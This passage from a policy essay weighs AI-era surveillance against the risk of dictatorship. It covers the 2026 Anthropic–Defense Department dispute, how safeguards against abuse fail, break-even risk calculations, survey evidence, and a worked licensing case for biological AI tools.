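Spreading data among many owners is therefore not enough to disperse power. In the earlier health ministry example, leaving records with forty hospitals protects patients only if each hospital is allowed to refuse a request and somebody can see how many requests the ministry has made.

The comparison can't show how common these problems are. Sania and colleagues studied only six systems, chosen partly because enough information about them existed in English. The systems differ greatly in scale and purpose, and much about them is secret. The researchers also left the features that might prevent abuse for later work, so their results show how abuse can happen in a democracy but not how likely it is. The form of government may still affect whether anyone can stop a bad system. Officials formally dismantled only one of the six, SlimmeCheck,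 but the American and British systems were still expanding.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

A supplier can also try to limit what a government does with its technology. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Defense Department used its model.

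In autumn 2025 the Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

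Anthropic argued, as Amodei had, that existing law did not anticipate AI surveillance, and said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The Department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal. The administration also insisted that control of military operations belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

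The Department also had a practical worry. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, a senior official feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who sides with the Department, stresses that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026).

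Both sides' claims about the law can be true. Both contracts would rule out illegal surveillance, but they differ over surveillance that is legal only because legislators never foresaw it, such as using AI to build profiles of millions of people from data that agencies can buy. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" would permit this. But a company's terms are a poor substitute for legislation, because nobody elected the company and the government can look for another supplier. Congress could settle the matter by deciding which kinds of AI surveillance to forbid.

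Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had exceeded its powers under one of the statutes. She pointed out that the Department had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. She also said the Department was free to choose another supplier.

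The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other statute, a 2018 law on supply chain security. In April it declined to suspend the designation under that law while it considered the case (order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026)). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the law covers a supplier that may restrict how its product works, even with good motives, and that the Department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

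Both rulings remain in force. The Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it can't enforce the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the other case on 13 October. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* A defence bill before Congress in July would have barred the government from designating an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

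The judges in effect disagreed about function creep, or whether a power to keep saboteurs out of military systems also covers a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. Henderson warned that if it does, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Department's demands or risk the same label. Suppliers' terms would then be an even weaker safeguard than they already are.

### Whether surveillance creates attackers

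Surveillance and repression may also increase the number of people who want to attack. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the attackers who cannot be deterred. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie comes to despise humanity after seeing Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which expanding surveillance slowly becomes totalitarian and produces more attackers, whom the state then uses to justify more surveillance.

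He offers no data, and a novel can show only that such a path is imaginable. Even in the novel, no state persecutes Ye's main ally, who turns against humanity because of radical environmentalism. Studies of ordinary terrorism give the argument some support. In 2009 the criminologists Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British strategies against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Overall, they found more evidence that the strategies provoked new attacks than that they deterred them, although fewer attacks followed one large military operation. But the strategies were highly visible uses of force against a community in conflict with the state, so the findings are weak evidence about quiet data collection or about people who want to destroy civilisation.

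Whether radicalisation would cancel the benefit of surveillance depends on how much the surveillance improves policing. With eight attempted attacks, raising the share that police stop from 90% to 95% cuts the chance that at least one succeeds from 57% to 34%. If the surveillance also doubled the number of attempts, the chance would return to 56%. Raising the share from 99% to 99.87% would still reduce that chance unless attempts increased almost eightfold. The radicalisation argument is therefore strongest against intrusive systems that improve policing only a little.

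### What each safeguard stops and how it fails

Safeguards against abuse often fail together, because a government that controls the legislature can rewrite the rules, choose the overseers and extend its own powers. A safeguard that stops a dishonest official may therefore do little against a hostile government. Treating failures as independent can understate this risk, since five safeguards that each failed one time in five would then all fail together only about three times in 10,000.

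Limiting a system to a narrow purpose by law stops officials from quietly finding new uses for it and gives employees grounds to refuse an order. This limit is stronger if the law names forbidden uses and courts reject evidence that comes from them. It fails when the legislature widens the purpose, as Singapore's did after police had used the contact-tracing data, or when the law has a broad security exemption, as Russia's does.

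Requiring several keyholders to agree before anyone can unlock data stops one corrupt custodian from acting alone. If three of five must agree and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is below 1%. That protection disappears if one minister appoints all five. Keyholders may also approve every request out of habit, and they can't control copies that officials make after unlocking the data.

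Tamper-evident logs stop people from hiding searches after the fact. Each entry contains a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry makes the later fingerprints wrong. An operator could hide the change by recalculating those fingerprints, so an outside body should regularly receive the latest one. A log doesn't show whether someone photographed a screen, and users can still give false reasons for their searches. The vague entries in Flock's records made audits ineffective even though users had logged their searches.

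Independent audits can find errors and abuse that the operator has missed or hidden, but auditors often can't make anyone act on their findings. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck after tests showed it performed worse than the existing process. It was still a pilot, so the city could abandon it easily. In Britain, researchers at the University of Essex raised serious concerns about London's facial recognition trials in 2019, but police use of the technology has grown since. A government should decide before a trial what results would end it, and should not be able to dismiss the auditor for reporting them.

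Expiry dates stop a power from continuing just because nobody has reviewed it. If a system has a 0.5% yearly chance of abuse, comes up for renewal every five years and has an even chance of ending each time, the chance of abuse over its lifetime is about 5%. If renewal is automatic, the chance over 50 years is 22%. South Africa's constitution makes later renewals harder by requiring a 60% vote in the National Assembly for every extension of a state of emergency after the first. A governing party with a large enough majority can still renew the power indefinitely.

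Deleting records protects people from later governments better than any rule about access, because a later government can repeal the rule but can't recover the deleted records. Deletion fails if backups or copies at other agencies survive, or if a court orders a company to keep data, as happened to OpenAI. It can also destroy evidence of abuse. An agency can reduce this risk by deleting the personal data but keeping the log of who searched it and why.

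A power to switch the system off can end abuse that the other safeguards failed to prevent. Someone outside the agency that runs the system must hold this power, and a shutdown should trigger deletion of the records, or the agency will still have them. The power is hard to use if people depend on the system for something else. Moscow could not switch off Sfera entirely without stopping passengers from paying with their faces. Keeping surveillance separate from everyday services makes a shutdown easier, and regular trial shutdowns would reveal any dependence before an emergency. But a shutdown could help an attacker who timed a plot for it, so whoever holds the switch needs a less intrusive way to watch the most dangerous chokepoints while the system is off.

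## Comparing the risks and reaching a decision

Even with good safeguards, a measure that makes a catastrophe less likely can make dictatorship somewhat more likely. If every other available design is worse in some respect, someone still has to judge whether the protection is worth the added risk.

### The break-even point

Suppose a measure cuts the risk of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% a decade and raises the risk of a lasting dictatorship from 1% to 1.5%. Because the first risk falls by twice as much as the second rises, the measure does more good than harm only if the dictatorship would be less than twice as bad as the catastrophe.

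The break-even weight is the number of percentage points removed divided by the number added. The starting levels don't matter, so cutting the catastrophe risk from 20% to 19% would give the same answer.

| Assumption | Catastrophe risk removed (points) | Dictatorship risk added (points) | Worth it if dictatorship is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times as bad |
| The measure works half as well | 0.5 | 0.5 | equally bad |
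| Abuse is a tenth as likely | 1 | 0.05 | 20 times as bad |
| One catastrophe in five would itself lead to dictatorship | 1 | 0.3 | 3.3 times as bad |
| The threat lasts one decade but the powers last five | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 times as bad |

Halving the protection has the same effect as doubling the added risk of dictatorship. The answer therefore depends most on the less certain estimate, which is usually the risk of dictatorship.

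Published estimates of the risk of lasting totalitarianism are little more than guesses. In a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, quoted on Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease and raises it to 25% if only one is left. 80,000 Hours' own estimate for roughly the next century is about 0.3%, which is the product of three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody tries it and a 5% chance that they succeed.

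Spread evenly over time, these estimates come to about 0.05% a decade for Caplan and 0.03% for 80,000 Hours, far below the 1% in the example. If the measure raised Caplan's figure by half, it would add only about 0.026 percentage points, and the break-even weight would be about 40. But a dictatorship that rules one country for thirty years is much more likely than one that lasts a millennium, and much less bad, so combining the probability of one with the badness of the other gives a meaningless answer.

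### How bad dictatorship is compared with extinction

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) groups extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and "unrecoverable dystopia" together because each locks humanity into a bad future. His reasoning is persuasive if much of what makes extinction terrible is the loss of everything that could have come afterwards, since a permanent dictatorship could also cause most of that loss.

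Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0 and permanent dictatorship *v*. Dictatorship is then 1 − *v* times as bad as extinction. If life under it is worth nothing overall, the two are equally bad and the measure in the original example is worth adopting. Dictatorship would be twice as bad only if *v* were −1, as far below extinction as a good future is above it. 80,000 Hours thinks permanent totalitarianism could be worse than extinction, but saying it is twice as bad is a much stronger claim.

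The comparison depends heavily on whether humanity could recover from the catastrophe. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as deaths*, Karnofsky asks whether preventing extinction is like saving the 8 billion people alive today or the 625 quadrillion who could ever be born. If only people alive today count, a permanent world dictatorship that made every life worthless would be about seven times as bad as a pandemic that killed 1.2 billion people but left the long-term future intact. Counting all possible people raises that to about 500 million times as bad, and then even a chance of permanence too small to measure would settle every decision. It is safer to calculate separately for dictatorships that people could end and those they could not, and to be suspicious of a conclusion that depends entirely on the second calculation.

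Ord's category also depends on a moral theory. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia points out that a classical utilitarian might call a world dystopian even if everyone in it permanently lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because far more happiness would have been possible. So officials who agree about every probability could still disagree about the weight.

Caplan is more worried that efforts to prevent catastrophe will produce the dictatorship. In extracts on Econlib (2005), he asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He argues that a regime needs committed successors to last, but while freer countries exist, it must either expose them to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals and could shut out such influences. He concludes that uniting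 the world against a threat may be more dangerous than the threat itself, and that "moderation and inaction are underrated".

Caplan's evidence for inaction includes countries that "did nothing" about poverty and often grew rich. But a country can change its poverty policy later, while it may be too late to change course after an engineered virus is released. His conclusion also depends on his view of the other risks, and in 2008 nuclear war was the only other threat in the book that gave him pause. His 25% risk of totalitarianism under a single world state comes to about 0.3% a decade. If such a state removed one percentage point of extinction risk each decade, it would be worth having unless totalitarianism were more than about 3.5 times as bad as extinction. Someone could therefore accept Caplan's estimates of the risk of totalitarianism and still reject his advice.

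The risks of catastrophe and dictatorship also affect each other. Bayesian Investor's 2008 review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* highlights one chapter's claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. Dictatorship could therefore make a later catastrophe more or less likely.

### Rights as limits on the calculation

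Some philosophers think a government may not trade certain rights for safety, no matter how much safety it would gain. Their best argument is Waldron's objection to balancing, that rights exist to limit such trades. He adds that lawmakers made some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, absolute because people are tempted to rethink them in times of panic and anger. He accepts that a very large increase in danger may justify rethinking some other liberties.

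The main objection to absolute rules is that they can require people to let a disaster happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example of a hidden nuclear device that will kill a million people unless somebody tortures one innocent person. "Threshold deontologists" respond that rights hold until the consequences become bad enough, but they struggle to explain why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not 900 or 2,000. Because a measure against catastrophe usually offers only a small chance of preventing one, they also have to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million people counts as saving a thousand.

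The potential victims of an attack have rights too. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron (2009) considers whether people need security to enjoy any rights at all.

The threshold view is especially useful for protective measures when the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. Asking a biologist for identification then needs much less justification than detaining her without trial. A government could list in advance what it will not do on the basis of a risk estimate, such as torture or detention by ethnic origin, and compare risks only among the remaining options. The estimates in this field are far too uncertain to justify exceptions to that list.

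### When to try a measure and when not to wait

A temporary measure can be worth adopting even when the permanent version is not. Suppose that dictatorship and catastrophe are equally bad, and that a measure lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point per decade. Officials think it is equally likely to raise the risk of dictatorship by 0.1 or 2 points, an average of 1.05. Adopting it for the whole decade would therefore raise the combined risk by 0.05 points on average.

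Now suppose the government tries it for two years, learns which figure is right, and continues only if the risk is low. The trial loses 0.01 points on average. Half the time, the government then gains 0.72 points over the remaining eight years. The overall gain is 0.35 points on average, which is better than either permanent adoption or doing nothing.

This gain depends on the government's willingness to end a harmful measure. If it did so only half the time, the gain would fall to 0.15 points, and if it never did, the trial would be no better than permanent adoption. An end date is therefore of very little use if legislators extend it automatically, as British legislators did with anti-terrorism powers.

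A trial can't show directly whether a safety measure prevents catastrophes. If the risk is 2% a decade, two years will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe, whether or not the measure is in place. Officials can instead track how many innocent people it flags, how often staff misuse its records and whether hired testers can get around it.

Waiting to act can be irreversible. The philosopher Michael Huemer normally defends libertarianism, but in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) he, like Bostrom, thinks that cheap destructive technology may require monitoring everybody, officials above all. He warns that a catastrophe from such technology may seem improbable until it is too late to prevent. His warning supports preparing early, but a surveillance state could also be impossible to undo.

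It therefore helps to ask what each choice would make impossible later. A developer can still publish a model's weights after a six-month delay, but can't recall them once they're published. Over the very long term, such delays lose almost nothing. *The precipice* estimates that reaching other galaxies a year later would lose about one part in five billion of humanity's potential. By that standard, a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would gain 5,000 times what it lost. But the estimate leaves out people alive now, some of whom might die waiting for a medicine. It also supports delaying only dangerous technology, not protection against it.

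### What people say they would give up

Officials could ask the public how to weigh liberty against safety. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) reports online surveys on this question during the COVID-19 pandemic, with about 550,000 responses from 15 countries. One survey covered about 1,000 people a week in each of 13 countries from March 2020 to January 2021. The other covered 13,352 people in seven countries in spring 2020.

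Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to sacrifice their own rights during such a crisis for the health and well-being of society. Alsan and colleagues counted anyone who answered above 5 as willing. Early in the pandemic, 83% of respondents in China, about 61% in the United States and 42% in Japan met that threshold.

Disadvantaged people were less willing. The poorest quarter of respondents were 14 percentage points less willing than the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. South Koreans who had fled the North, or had close relatives who did, were also much less willing than other South Koreans. People with more reason to fear the state may value protection from it more highly, and a national average does not show these differences.

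In an experiment within the second survey, half the participants outside China first saw information about how fast the disease could spread and overwhelm hospitals. Alsan and colleagues estimate that the added worry made people 16 points more willing to give up their own rights. On average, participants who had not seen the information wanted the tracking of everyone's phones to save at least 55 of every 100 people who would otherwise die. The added worry lowered this figure by about 14.

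Information about abuses had the opposite effect. In *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) told some of their 8,206 participants in five Western democracies how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. These people became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them in the long term.

The answers are evidence of real preferences, since in a separate test they correlated with people's choices about donating to civil liberties groups and promoting petitions. But if reading a page of information can shift them in either direction, they can't provide a fixed weight for the break-even calculation. They also can't show whether a measure works, or whether people who accept it in a crisis would accept it for thirty years. The surveys concerned a disease that respondents were living through, so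 the percentages may not apply to AI risks that few people have experienced.

### A licence for biological AI tools

Suppose a health ministry wants to license everyone who uses an advanced biological AI tool. Developers would log every query and send the logs to a ministry database, where police could search them for five years. The country has 40,000 users. The figures in this case are invented.

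The ministry first describes the threat, which is a trained biologist working alone who uses a tool to redesign a virus so that it spreads more easily and evades DNA screening. He would still have to obtain the DNA, grow the virus and release it, so the tool helps with only one stage.

Licensing and logging are hard to enforce because anyone can download most of these tools and run them without either. The ministry's testers find only five tools that offer dangerous help that no downloadable tool provides. All five run on their developers' own servers, and 3,000 scientists use them.

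Licensing only those five would stop the same attacks as the original proposal and expose 37,000 fewer people, so the original can be ruled out. The remaining trade-off is between compulsory DNA screening alone, which needs no record of anyone's queries but could miss an unfamiliar sequence, and screening combined with the narrow licence.

To limit abuse, developers would keep the logs for one year, encrypted with a key split between a court and a scientific academy. The law would forbid using the logs for immigration checks or to investigate ordinary crimes. The office could not refuse anyone because of nationality, and applicants could appeal. The scheme would end after two years unless the legislature renewed it.

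The ministry estimates that, with DNA screening already in place, the five tools create a 0.5% risk per decade of an attack that kills 20 million people. The licence would cut this risk by a tenth, or 0.05 percentage points. Over two years, that is a cut of 0.01 points, which would save an expected 2,000 lives. A dictator would have little use for logs on 3,000 scientists. Even if the logs added 0.001 points per decade to the risk of a lasting national dictatorship, that dictatorship would have to be worse than a billion deaths to outweigh the benefit.

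Delays to research matter much more. If the licence held up a treatment that would save 1,000 people a month, a two-month delay would cancel the licence's benefit. If the licence cut the risk by only a hundredth, it would save an expected 200 lives, and a six-day delay would cancel that. The office should therefore let scientists whose universities vouch for them start work while it considers their applications.

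The decision therefore depends on the estimate of how well the licence works, which the ministry can partly test. Supervised teams could apply with false credentials and try to produce equally dangerous designs with downloadable tools. On the figures above, the ministry should adopt the narrow licence for two years and commit in writing to ending it early if a downloadable tool catches up. Meanwhile, it should ask the five developers not to publish their weights.

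### Errors that would change the answer

A ministry that counted only what it could measure would have got this case wrong, because it could count the applications and the working days they took, but the 2,000 lives will only ever be an estimate. A security agency tends to make the opposite mistake, because it can count the suspects it flags but not the scientists who abandon a field. Giving an unmeasured effect a wide range of possible values is better than leaving it out, which treats it as zero.

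The comparison should also discount both the measure and its alternative for the chance that they fail, though it is easy to do this for only one of them. Bostrom's critics doubt that governments would use mass surveillance well. In the original break-even example, a 60% chance that the government runs the system competently would lower the break-even weight from 2 to 1.2. But one of these critics, in the discussion of the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, says that really good vaccines or protective equipment would be enough, which assumes that they would work and arrive in time.

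Totals can also hide an unequal burden. If the licence takes up 6,000 working days a year, that is an average of two days for each of the 3,000 scientists. But if the office approves most applicants immediately and investigates 100 foreign-born scientists at length, each of those 100 could lose 60 days. The ministry should publish waiting times by nationality and employer, and hire enough staff to shorten the longest ones.
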